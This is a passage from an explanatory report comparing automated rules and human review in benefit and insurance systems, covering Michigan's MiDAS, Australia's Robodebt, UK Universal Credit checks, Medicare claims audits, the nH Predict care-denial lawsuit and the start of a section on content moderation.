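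A reversal also didn't always mean that the claimant had been paid correctly. When the original finding rested on averaged wages, the agency reversed it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. Some of those claimants may have worked while claiming benefits. FAST Enterprises, one of the software's suppliers, planned to make a similar argument in court, and the argument is fair even though FAST was a defendant. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2021), FAST intended to call an agency employee to testify that the re-review had used different rules and criteria, so a "reversal rate" above 90% was misleading.

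The agency also said that in most cases reversed in the latest review, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. This is hard to reconcile with its own figures from May. If the agency lacked weekly wages for most of the reversed cases that involved staff, it could not have known that those claimants had been overpaid.

Even with these reservations, the 44% is strong evidence that adding a person to the process had not been enough. Staff had taken part in thousands of cases that relied on averaged wages and had not stopped the averages from being used. Some staff may have deferred to the software, and others may have followed the agency's instructions, since averaging was its practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. An investigator who only checks the division will get $420 for Ben. To clear him, the investigator has to doubt that the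 figure means anything and ask the employer when he stopped work.

### Averaging in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged a year's income across fortnights. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on it in July 2023. For years before the scheme, Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, had compared the income people declared with the annual totals their employers reported to the tax office. This produced about 300,000 mismatches a year, and compliance officers examined the roughly 20,000 that looked most serious. They asked people for payslips and could use legal powers to get pay records from employers. Officers averaged income only as a last resort.

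Under the scheme, which began in 2015 and moved online in 2016, the government largely stopped making enquiries to employers. It told people to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If they did not reply or could not find the records, the system divided the annual total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt. By late 2016 Centrelink was starting about 20,000 reviews a week, as many as its officers had previously done in a year.

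The old process must have missed some real overpayments, since officers left more than nine in ten mismatches unexamined. But the government could increase the volume only because it had stopped getting payslips, which was the slowest step and also the one that showed whether a debt existed.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, noticed the fault before the scheme began. In late 2014 they advised that averaging did not fit the law, which assessed income fortnight by fortnight. After the online system launched, people who received debt notices began to dispute them publicly. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior managers that the system was raising false debts. From March that year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The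 government did not appeal against these unpublished rulings and continued the scheme. It did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, when it was about to concede a case in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

### Why the errors looked like results

If two caseworkers disagree about a claimant, a supervisor who compares their decisions can see that at least one is mistaken. Software that applies a wrong rule, such as averaging a claimant's wages, makes the same error every time, so checking its decisions for consistency won't reveal the error. An auditor who compares the decisions with the written procedure won't find it either, because the software has followed the procedure.

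The totals from a faulty system can look like success. In 2015 Michigan officials said MiDAS was saving money and rooting out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). The agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, MIRS News Service reports. Penalties would also have risen if the agency had really become better at catching fraud.

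To show that a particular debt was false, someone had to reconstruct the person's working weeks from evidence outside the match, as Ana's caseworker did. In practice, the accused often had to do this themselves. *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent* (Kruth, 2015) describes the case of George Patterson, who went through a long and costly process to clear his name. He happened to have kept paperwork from ten or fifteen years back, which few people do.

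Judges who heard appeals also examined individual cases. Michigan's auditor found in February 2016 that fraud findings had been upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But overturning a finding did not change the formula, which kept producing new ones, and the backlog of appeals had passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

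The Australian lawyers are an exception because they found the error without opening a single file. They compared the formula with the law and saw that an annual total could not give the fortnightly figures the law required. A close reader can therefore spot a wrong rule, but needs the cases to learn how often it goes wrong and for whom. Australia had both kinds of evidence by early 2017, and its failure from then on was refusing to act on it.

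### Whether testing would have been enough

For the most part, neither state needed thousands of caseworkers to discover the problem with averaging. A proper test before launch, using a few past cases with known dates, would have exposed it at far less cost than having a person review every file. The argument for discretionary review is therefore weaker here than the scale of the harm suggests.

Ordinary acceptance testing can miss a wrong rule because it checks whether software does what the customer ordered. Kohl cites the supplier of MiDAS as maintaining that the system worked as the state intended, and that may well be true of the averaging. A test using people with steady wages would also have passed, since the formula is correct for them. So would a test that treated past overpayment decisions as correct, if staff had made those decisions by averaging. A useful test needs true weekly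 wages, which somebody has to collect from payslips and employers, as a good caseworker does, for a small sample of people before launch.

A better formula would not have solved every problem. Broe's unread messages were a fault in how the agency reached people, and a laboratory test with cooperative claimants would probably have missed it. Random audits after launch, in which staff phoned claimants, could have found both faults within weeks. In Australia the obstacle was different, because officials had already heard from their lawyers what a failed test would have shown.

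### Michigan's 2026 case reader

Michigan's Department of Health and Human Services has started using an AI tool to read cases in another benefit programme, the federal Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people buy food. Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the tool runs on Google's Vertex AI platform. Staff can review only a small share of cases by hand, and the department hopes to scan every case before it pays and direct staff to those most likely to contain an error.

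The design differs from MiDAS in three ways. The tool flags discrepancies, but eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. The check comes before payment, when a household can still find last month's payslip, whereas MiDAS checked claims going back years. The department also uses software to read documents such as payslips, which show the pay period that a quarterly total leaves out, and a person can verify the result.

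These features would protect Ben only if staff have time to question a flag and are free to reject it. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents people on benefits, told Michigan Advance that reviewers need to know the system's limits so they don't defer to it too much. She also asked how well the department had tested the tool. The department's answers to Michigan Advance included no test results.

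The department has a financial reason to look harder for payment errors than for wrongful refusals. Under a 2025 federal law, a state's share of SNAP costs will depend on its payment error rate. That rate does not count eligible households that the state turned away, so a rule that wrongly refused people could be applied across the system without raising the rate.

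## Benefit claims that pass every automated check

Michigan and Australia went wrong by averaging earnings over long periods. Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people with little or no income, avoids this problem for employees. Employers report wages to the tax authority through payroll, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses those reports to calculate each month's payment. The DWP still overpays billions of pounds of Universal Credit a year, much of it on claims that don't conflict with any of the records its software checks.

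Cara, an invented claimant, works in a shop and cuts hair in the evenings. The department gets her shop wages from payroll data but relies on her to report her haircut earnings. Her benefit falls by 55p for each extra pound she earns, so if she leaves out £400 from haircuts one month, the department overpays her by £220. The payroll figure is accurate and the formula is right, so her claim triggers no automated check. The department also relies largely on claimants to report how much they have saved, whether a partner has moved in, and how long they have spent abroad.

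According to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official fiscal forecaster, payroll data have reduced overpayments linked to employees' wages (*Welfare trends report*, 2026). Other overpayments grew, including those caused by undeclared savings, which rose from an average of 0.2% of spending on Universal Credit and the benefits it replaced in the years to 2018-19 to an average of 1.4% since then. Universal Credit applies savings limits to everyone, whereas the tax credits it replaced had none, so more people now have savings to declare. The increase therefore doesn't show that people switched to kinds of fraud the software couldn't detect.

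Overpayments for housing costs also rose, from 0.2% to 0.7%. Local councils used to run housing benefit, and the OBR suggests that moving the work to a national department may have lost some of the local knowledge that helped staff spot implausible claims.

### The annual estimate

The department measures its losses with a random audit. For 2025-26, a specialist team reviewed 3,998 Universal Credit claims, or 0.07% of the caseload, according to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). The team interviews claimants and asks for documents. It is part of the department but separate from the staff who run the benefit.

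The result was an overpayment rate of 8.5%, or £6.7 billion. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) compares this with 9.7% the year before, which DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) revises to 9.5%. The fall from the revised figure is not statistically significant, but the fall in overpayments from under-declared earnings, from 2.5% of spending to 1.8%, is.

If a claimant sends no evidence and the claim ends, the team assumes fraud. Most of the revision came from the department's decision to remove that assumption when the person claims again and the evidence checks out, which took £130 million off the earlier year's total. The department classes about four-fifths of Universal Credit overpayments as fraud, but it only has to suspect intent to do so.

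The shares in this table are the OBR's figures for Universal Credit in 2025-26. The other columns show what a database could hold about each fact.

| Cause of overpayment | Share | What automated data can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | Employees' wages, other benefits | Cash and self-employed earnings |
| Who lives in the household | 24% | Two adults at one address | Whether they are a couple |
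| Savings | 16% | Bank balances, if banks supply them | Whose money it is, and assets held elsewhere |
| Housing costs | 10% | Conflicting addresses | Whether the claimant lives there and pays the rent |
| Other or unknown | 19% | Varies | Varies |

The last row includes time abroad. It matters more for Pension Credit, a benefit for older people on low incomes, where it accounted for £122 million of overpayments in 2024-25. Travel records could in principle reveal much of this.

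Until 2021-22, reviewers auditing the State Pension checked only DWP's own records for official mistakes. Since then they have also contacted pensioners and reviewed the whole claim, and DWP reports that this uncovered new types of error. DWP overpays only about 0.2% of State Pension spending, but reviewers would not have known that from the records alone.

### Targeted Case Review

In 2022 the department began a programme called Targeted Case Review, in which people check existing Universal Credit claims for errors. According to the NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), simple rules pick out claims with activity or circumstances that suggest a higher risk of error, and the department adds some at random to look for new types of error.

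An agent reads the claim and asks the claimant for evidence, such as bank statements or proof of rent. The claimant has two weeks to send it and may lose payments if they miss the deadline. The agent then studies the evidence, prepares questions and interviews the claimant by phone. Agents can send reminders, pause a review if someone is in hospital, and refer suspected fraud to investigators. About 2,600 agents work for a contractor, TP, and must refer entitlement decisions to the department's own staff.

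These agents have time to do the job. In 2024-25, about 6,000 agents each completed an average of 1.07 reviews a day. By March 2025, the programme had reviewed 1.15 million claims and found 243,600 incorrect, some of them underpaid, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025).

| | 2022-23 | 2023-24 | 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews completed | 24,180 | 202,130 | 923,630 |
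| Claims found incorrect | 32% | 24% | 20% |

The department had expected 24% in 2024-25. Its specialist team found errors in 24% of the claims it drew at random that year, a higher rate than agents found in claims chosen for their risk. The department told the NAO that the two exercises aren't closely comparable. The specialists record errors of as little as 10p, while the agents look for larger ones.

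The 10p threshold may explain the whole gap, but the agents may also be missing errors. The department said in 2024 that targeting finds more error, by around 12 percentage points. If it was comparing targeted claims with random ones reviewed by the same agents, those agents were finding errors in only about one random claim in ten, less than half the specialists' rate. The department could find out how much of the gap the threshold explains by having specialists repeat a sample of the agents' reviews.

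The reviews cost about £358 million over the three years, or roughly £310 each. The department estimates that they saved £581 million up to March 2025, or £1,168 million including the overpayments they prevented after that date. Both estimates depend on an assumption about how long each error would have lasted if nobody had found it. The department changed its assumptions in 2023-24, which raised the estimated savings from errors found from 2024-25 onwards.

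In its March 2026 forecast, the OBR estimates savings of £0.7 billion for £0.3 billion spent in 2025-26. The saving is for the year to September. The department plans to spend £300 million to £400 million a year on the programme, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a summary of a parliamentary committee's report. The reviews therefore seem to pay for themselves, though the net gain is much smaller than the headline savings suggest.

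The programme is better suited to finding mistakes than to detecting gaming. According to Civil Service World's *DWP taskforce hits £1bn savings milestone by spotting overpayments*, the department says the reviews are not "designed to detect attempts to deceive". Cara could send genuine statements from the account that receives her shop wages, and if her haircut customers pay in cash, the agent would see nothing odd. The agent might still ask whether she does any other work, and she would then have to lie to a person or admit to the haircuts.

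The department also automates some of what agents learn. Agents found that many people weren't regularly reporting changes in their lives, so the department is introducing prompts that ask all claimants to confirm or correct their details. It expects these to save about £1 billion over five years. The prompts should help with people who forgot to report a change, but someone who is hiding a partner can confirm the false details.

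### When governments relaxed their checks

In March 2020 claims for Universal Credit surged, and the department eased its checks on identity, household circumstances and tenancy agreements. It stopped asking self-employed people to show that they had a credible business. It also suspended the minimum income floor, which treats established self-employed people as earning at least a set amount, so that declaring less doesn't increase their benefit.

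Among people who joined in the following year, overpayments reached 25.8% of spending, compared with 9.8% for everyone else. New claimants usually have higher overpayment rates than existing ones, and the pandemic brought in many self-employed people, whose rates are higher still. But the OBR found that the mix of new claimants explained only about a tenth of the rise in the overall rate. It considers the relaxed checks the main cause, but says financial need and a greater willingness to commit fraud may also have contributed.

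The 16-point gap doesn't measure the value of human review alone, because the department had also suspended a fixed rule, the income floor. The department estimates that this suspension added between 0.7% and 1.5% of spending to overpayments in 2020-21. The overall overpayment rate rose by about five percentage points, so the suspension may account for between a seventh and three-tenths of the increase.

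From October 2021 the department invited self-employed people who had started claiming during the pandemic to the check they had skipped. Many closed their claims rather than present a business plan, and the self-employed caseload fell by about 56,000, or 11%. Reviewing the existing files could not have had this effect, because the claimants were responding to the prospect of being questioned. Some of those who left may have been entitled to the money but found the meeting too daunting.

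In 2020 the US Small Business Administration reduced its review of businesses' applications for pandemic disaster loans. Software recommended applications for approval, and staff could approve them in batches with little or no scrutiny of each one. In 2023 the agency's inspector general estimated that $136 billion of the loans, about a third of the total, were potentially fraudulent. The agency disagreed, and put likely fraud across all its pandemic relief programmes at $36 billion. The inspector general relied largely on automated searches of loan data for signs such as many applications from one internet address, so better software could have stopped some of these loans without anyone reading the files.

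### Errors that better data could catch

The British department also misses errors that it could find in its own records. In 2025-26 it overpaid an estimated £62 million across the benefits it measured because it did not account for people's income from other benefits. It often classes these cases as the claimant's error, but the NAO disagrees because the department already knows which benefits it pays. Finding these errors requires computer systems that share data, and phoning claimants would be a poor substitute. The auditors visited a service centre and found that staff could enter addresses in several formats, which made it harder to match records for the same person.

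Savings may also become easier to check automatically. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), an Act that became law in December 2025 lets the department require banks to help verify eligibility. Universal Credit falls once savings pass £6,000 and stops above £16,000, so a bank can compare a balance with a fixed limit. IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026) explains that the checks do not give the department access to full bank statements. Someone will therefore still have to ask whether £17,000 in Cara's account is hers or money she looks after for her mother.

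In November 2026, a minister confirmed in a written answer that the department had issued its first notice to a bank (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). She would not name the bank or the benefits the notice covered, partly because fraudsters could use such details to get around the check. A week later, *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped* (Lynch, 2026) reported that the Chancellor had dropped a plan to let officials see Universal Credit applicants' savings. This plan may be separate from the bank checks. The OBR had expected the bank checks to save £0.3 billion in 2030-31. Undeclared savings cost about £1.1 billion in Universal Credit alone in 2025-26.

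### Models that choose cases for caseworkers

Software can also help decide which claims people should read. Since 2022 the department has used a machine-learning model to score requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. High-scoring requests go to a caseworker, who makes the decision. The department mixes in randomly chosen requests and hides the scores, so caseworkers can't tell why they received a case. This guards against deference to the model and allows a fair comparison with random selection. The model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk.

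It also sent for review too many requests from people aged 45 and over and from non-UK nationals, relative to the fraud that caseworkers confirmed in those groups. The typical delay was one day, but the people affected also had to find extra evidence. The NAO reports estimated savings of £4.4 million over three years, a very small amount compared with the savings from case reviews, although advances are a much smaller target.

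Beating random selection is a low bar, as the inspectors in Gujarat showed. Amsterdam set up a harder test in 2023, when it tried out a model called Smart Check alongside its own caseworkers. The model scored new welfare applications to decide which ones to investigate, as caseworkers normally did. The city had trained it on past investigations, found that it wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality, and adjusted the training data to correct this.

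A 2025 joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported that the model did no better than the caseworkers on live applications. Its bias had also changed direction, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Amsterdam abandoned the project. The caseworkers' own choices may also have been biased, and a short pilot of one model is weak evidence of what a better one could do. But the city still had a working alternative, because its caseworkers had kept choosing cases throughout the trial.

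## Health insurance claims and the medical record behind them

A caseworker has to ask Cara about her haircuts, but the fact a health insurer needs is usually already in the notes that doctors and hospitals keep on their patients. They normally send the insurer a bill with codes and leave out the notes, and American insurers pay most bills on the codes alone.

The best public figures come from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for the services they provide. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers a monthly amount for each member, and the insurers pay for the care.

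### How Medicare pays a claim

A claim identifies the patient and the provider, and gives the dates, the services and the reason for them, nearly all in standard codes. Contractors for traditional Medicare processed more than 1.1 billion claims in the 2023 fiscal year and paid out about $431.5 billion, according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026) by MedPAC, a commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

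The contractors' software puts each claim through automated tests called edits. It first checks that the claim is complete and that the patient is enrolled. Then it compares the claim with earlier ones and rejects exact duplicates. Near-duplicates need more care because a surgeon may have done the same operation on both knees. A two-letter code for left or right usually shows whether the claims are duplicates, and staff may review those that remain unclear.

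The software then applies Medicare's rules on coverage and payment, which include more than 4.5 million edits for codes that don't belong together or quantities that make no sense. One edit stops a doctor from billing for a heart rhythm strip on top of the full electrocardiogram that already includes it, and another stops a claim for trimming 13 toenails.

If a claim has no errors and needs no investigation, the contractor must pay it within 30 days or owe interest. Staff can ask for the medical record to check whether a service was necessary, but they do this for only a small number of claims.

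### A valid claim that the notes don't support

Dev, an invented patient of 71, sees his doctor about his blood pressure. The doctor bills for a long, complex visit at $130.

| On the claim | What the software checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dev's Medicare number | He is enrolled | Pass |
| The doctor's number | She is enrolled | Pass |
| Date of visit | It is recent enough, and nobody has billed for the visit already | Pass |
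| Diagnosis: high blood pressure | The code exists | Pass |
| Service: long, complex visit | It doesn't conflict with other codes | Pass |

The doctor's note reads "BP normal, same tablets, back in six months" and records a ten-minute visit. That supports a short visit at $60, so Medicare has overpaid by $70. No further automated check on this claim would have caught the overpayment, because the claim doesn't contain the length of the visit or what the doctor did.

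A reviewer who reads the note will catch the error. But if the doctor did spend forty minutes with Dev and then lost the note, the reviewer would have nothing to support the claim and would have to count all $130 as improper. If she instead saw him for ten minutes and pasted in a standard description of a long examination, the note would support the code and the reviewer would pass the claim.

### Reading the records of a random sample

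The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, estimates how much it pays in error through a random audit described in its *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*. CERT takes a separate random sample from each of several groups of claims and asks providers to send the records, normally within 45 days. Reviewers then check each claim against Medicare's rules on coverage, coding and payment. In 2025 the total sample was about 37,500 claims, or roughly one for every 30,000 that Medicare handles in a year.

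The estimated improper payment rate for fiscal 2025, which covers claims submitted between July 2023 and June 2024, was 6.55%, or $28.83 billion. The rate was 7.66% the year before, and MedPAC gives a peak of 12.7% for 2012. It varies by type of claim, from about 3% for hospital inpatient stays to 24% for medical equipment and supplies.

Missing or insufficient documentation accounted for 68% of the improper payments, or about $19.6 billion. The remaining $9.2 billion, about 2% of spending, came from incorrect codes, care that reviewers judged medically unnecessary, and other errors.

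In most of the documentation cases, a reviewer could not tell whether the payment was proper. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) says the improper payment rate does not measure fraud. Among sampled claims from skilled nursing facilities, which care for people recovering from illness or surgery, CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) counts 160 with a missing order and 66 with an inadequate clinician's certification. A patient whose order is missing may still have received the care she needed.

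The rate also leaves out some fraud. According to the same CMS report, payments that reviewers counted as correct may still include fraud, as in the case of Dev's doctor and her pasted examination. MedPAC describes a rheumatologist in Alaska who billed for 4,829 units of injectable medication after buying only 369. To expose that, someone had to compare the bills with the purchases. A reviewer with one patient's chart might have found a recorded injection and a matching claim.

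### How a diagnosis raises an insurer's payment

Medicare Advantage creates a different opportunity for gaming. If Medicare paid insurers the same amount for every member, they would profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. Medicare therefore multiplies a base payment by a risk score, which predicts what a member's care will cost. Certain diagnoses raise the score, and so the payment.

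Take Edith, an invented member aged 78, and a base payment of $1,000 a month. Her age and sex contribute 0.5 to her score and her diabetes adds 0.2, so the insurer receives $700 a month. If it also reports heart failure, worth another 0.3, her score becomes 1.0 and the payment rises to $1,000. The extra code is worth $3,600 a year. (The weights are invented, and the real formula has many more categories.)

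The heart failure code is valid, and the condition is common among people of Edith's age and often occurs with diabetes, so nothing about the code would make an edit reject it. The insurer receives the extra money whether or not anyone treats her heart, so there may be no treatment bill to compare the code with.

Insurers get most diagnoses from the records of members' visits. They can also search medical charts for diagnoses missing from those records, a process Medicare calls chart review. A chart review may find a real illness that a doctor forgot to code. MedPAC estimates that 2% to 3% of all Medicare Advantage members have diagnoses that raise the insurer's payment and come only from chart reviews.

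Insurers in Medicare Advantage record more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare do for similar patients. MedPAC lists several reasons, including more thorough documentation, different clinical judgement, and incorrect or fraudulent data. Audits count a diagnosis as improper only if the medical record doesn't support it. If a clinician has written "heart failure" in a patient's chart on thin evidence, and nobody has treated the patient for it since, the coder auditing the chart may have to accept the diagnosis. Human coders can catch an invented diagnosis, but the audit rule limits what they can do about one recorded mainly to increase payment.

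### Audits of the diagnoses

CMS estimates the rate of improper payments to Medicare Advantage insurers by checking the records of a random sample of members. For fiscal 2025, it sampled 930 people and estimated that 6.09% of payments, or $23.67 billion, were improper, up from 5.61% the year before. Most of this money was paid for diagnoses that the insurers' documents did not support. As with CERT, some of those people may have had the illness.

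Separate audits try to recover overpayments from particular insurers. Each audit examines a contract, which is an insurer's agreement with Medicare and can cover many thousands of members. Coders request the charts for a sample of those members and check whether the charts support each diagnosis that affected payment. In audits of 2007 data, most of the audited contracts had average overpayment rates well over 10%. CMS recovered $13.7 million from 37 contracts. For 2014 it audited about 200 contracts and identified only $13.5 million in overpayments.

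These sums were small because CMS claimed back only the overpayments for the people in the sample. Suppose coders check 200 of a contract's 50,000 members and find an average overpayment of $500. The insurer owes $100,000. If CMS could extrapolate that average to all 50,000 members, the insurer would owe $25 million. An insurer that faced only the smaller bill, several years later, had little financial reason to remove doubtful codes.

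In May 2025 CMS announced that it would audit every eligible contract every year, examine 35 to 200 members in each, and finish the audits for 2018 to 2024 by early 2026. It planned to expand its team of medical coders from 40 to about 2,000 by September 2025. Software would flag unsupported diagnoses, and the coders would verify the flags by hand.

The audits have moved more slowly than that. MedPAC's June 2026 report describes a newer schedule in which CMS would start the audits of 2020 to 2025 data by April 2027. That would nearly clear the backlog, but CMS had promised to finish most of those audits by an earlier date. In September 2025 a federal judge in Texas also struck down, on procedural grounds, the rule that allowed extrapolation.

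CMS has also narrowed the group it draws from. A model predicts how much each member's risk score would fall under audit, and coders look only at the top tenth for 2019 data and the top quarter for 2020. This should find more unsupported diagnoses per chart than random selection would, but CMS still needs its separate random sample to estimate the total.

Insurers can audit their own billing but may not welcome the findings. Two shareholders suing the leadership of UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, allege that the company shut down an internal audit of its Medicare billing (Hughes, 2026, *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*). Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, writes in *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit* (2026) that, according to the suit, the audit had found $200 million in unsupported diagnoses.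 The shareholders have yet to prove the allegation.

### Review before payment

Auditors who find an error years later have to recover the money. Medicare avoids this for some services, often cosmetic or open to overuse, by requiring prior authorisation, which means approval based on evidence submitted before treatment. Payments for braces and similar supports fell by 85% between 2021 and 2024 as CMS extended the requirement to more of them. Payments for repeated, scheduled ambulance trips fell by 79% between 2014 and 2024.

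These falls are large, but they don't show how many improper claims the reviews stopped. Some patients may have gone without transport they needed, and other policies changed in the same years. MedPAC declines to attribute the fall in home health care payments to a similar programme there, because the payment system had also changed.

Reviews of new hospices offer clearer evidence. After the number of new hospices grew rapidly, CMS began reviewing more of their claims before paying, starting in six states in September 2024. By June 2025, it had put 668 hospices through medical review and revoked the enrolment of 122. CMS chose a group it already suspected, so the proportion losing enrolment would probably be much lower among hospices in general.

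### Denials of care that patients were entitled to

The errors so far have been payments that Medicare should not have made. Medicare Advantage insurers also have a reason to refuse too much, because they keep what they don't spend on care. They require prior authorisation far more often than traditional Medicare does. In 2023 they made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions, compared with fewer than 400,000 in traditional Medicare, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

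The insurers refused 3.2 million requests that year, or about 6%. Patients and providers appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed roughly one refusal in ten. Because people choose whether to appeal, we can infer little from these results about the other 88%.

To learn about those, someone has to read a random sample of refusals. The inspector general of the US health department did this in a review published in April 2022, sampling 250 refused requests for prior authorisation and 250 refused payments from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Coding experts and doctors examined the files and concluded that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, and that 18% of the refused payments met both those rules and the insurer's own billing rules.

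Some insurers applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules don't contain, such as demanding an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others said documents were insufficient when the inspector general's reviewers found them adequate. Many of the wrongful payment denials happened because employees overlooked a document during a manual review, and others because software hadn't been programmed or updated correctly. It took a second set of reviewers, with no stake in the outcome, to find these errors.

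The 13% figure is a better guide to wrongful refusals than the 80%, though it is several years old. The reviewers judged the same files the insurers had, so the figure may be too low if doctors' offices left out documents that would have supported a request.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute about automated refusals concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others in its database to predict how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, and his estate is now the lead plaintiff in a class action that began in November 2023.

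The complaint over nH Predict alleges that about 90% of the refusals patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Many reports give the 90% figure as nH Predict's error rate, but it covers only the few refusals that were appealed, so it is not an error rate for refusals in general.

A prediction of this kind can be accurate on average and still be a poor basis for ending one person's care. Suppose that patients like Lokken need 19 days on average, with some needing 12 and others 40. The therapist who sees the patient on day 18 has better evidence of how long that patient will need than the database provides, but she can help only if she is free to act on it. Potter writes that in 2023 naviHealth set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Staff who disagreed with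 a prediction therefore had a strong reason to go along with it.

UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract continue. The contract claims depend partly on whether the company had promised members that clinicians would make these decisions. Potter reports that by late September 2026 the company had had to turn over internal information in the case, but the central allegations remained unproven. Humana, which used the same tool, faces a similar suit, and Cigna faces one over doctors who allegedly signed refusals in batches.

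Traditional Medicare is testing a related approach. In 2026 it began paying technology companies in six states to use AI to help review requests for selected services, such as some spinal injections and nerve stimulators. The test excludes emergency care and services that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed. Each company receives a share of the spending it averts, which rewards it for refusing requests, although the payment is adjusted for measures that include providers' experience.

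### Patterns that no single record shows

Medicare should not have people read every claim. At half an hour each, reading the records for 1.1 billion claims would take about 300,000 people working full time, and most of them would spend their days confirming ordinary visits and blood tests. Automated edits stop duplicate bills and impossible claims, such as one for a thirteenth toenail, before Medicare pays and at almost no cost.

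Edits also deny some claims wrongly. In 2024 traditional Medicare initially denied 8% of claims from hospitals and other facilities, 10% for doctors' and outpatient services, and 14% for equipment. These figures don't separate correct denials from wrong ones. A provider whose claim fails for a missing code can often correct and resubmit it, which is much easier than reconstructing ten-year-old payslips was for people in Michigan.

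Software has a further advantage when the evidence is spread across many claims. Suppose Dev's doctor bills for forty long visits on one Tuesday and convincingly documents each as lasting forty minutes. A reviewer who opens Dev's file will find nothing wrong, but a program that adds up the doctor's visits will find 26 hours and 40 minutes billed for a single day.

CMS has used software of this kind, the Fraud Prevention System, since 2011. Its models search claims for unusual billing patterns and rank the results for investigators, who can request records, visit a provider's premises and interview patients. Investigators may find fraud, or a specialist whose patients really are unusual. The system also identifies new edits that can stop similar claims before payment. CMS has recently begun running the system on claims before contractors pay them.

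The analysis still depends on somebody recognising what to look for. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Medicare*, a report on how CMS manages the risk of fraud in traditional Medicare. GAO found risks in inspector general reports that CMS had not identified or assessed in its own process. It also found that medical equipment suppliers could potentially get around enrolment screening. CMS knew of a weakness in that screening but had not assessed how likely fraud was or how much damage it could do. A supplier that gets through has a valid number to put on its claims, and the edits will accept that number.

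## Content moderation with and without human moderators

A Medicare reviewer who doubts a code can send for the patient's notes. Content moderators, who decide whether posts break an online platform's rules, usually have only the post and a little information about the account. Most can reach their own conclusion but don't choose their cases or look for more evidence, although a few specialised teams can. Facebook's staff normally get information from a relative before they remove a dead person's account, and may ask local partners about a rumour that could lead to violence, as Rosen explains in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

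### The path of a post

Suppose a user named Farah uploads a video of soldiers firing into a crowd. The platform's software first turns the file into a fingerprint and compares it with fingerprints of files the company has already banned. If it finds a match, it removes the video. This fixed rule works well on copies. After a gunman filmed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, people tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times, and software blocked about 1.2 million attempts.

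The bank also repeats any mistake that gets into it. The bank at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, once included a political cartoon of Colombian police beating a man. Meta's software took the cartoon down when users posted it. The Verge Today reports that 215 people appealed and 98% of them won. But Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board, a body it funds to review its decisions on individual posts, took up the case.

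If Farah's video is new, a classifier gives it a risk score. A classifier is software that has learned from past decisions to estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. The platform might remove anything that scores above 0.95, send anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a moderator, and leave the rest up unless users report it. Farah's video scores 0.8, so it goes to a moderator, who reads her caption asking for help in naming the dead and leaves the video up.

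Farah could have appealed a removal. YouTube gives creators 30 days to appeal, and a senior reviewer who didn't make the original decision then looks at the video, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

### What a post leaves out

Farah's caption explained why she had posted the video. Other posts can look the same whatever the person meant by them.

| What the software sees | Breaks the rules if | Acceptable if |
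|---|---|---|
| Film of an execution | An armed group is recruiting | A news outlet is reporting a war crime |
| "Let them starve, what a brave policy" | The writer means it | The writer is mocking a politician |
| A slur | A stranger aims it at someone | Members of the group use it among friends |
| A row of emoji | It is a drug dealer's price list | It is a birthday message |

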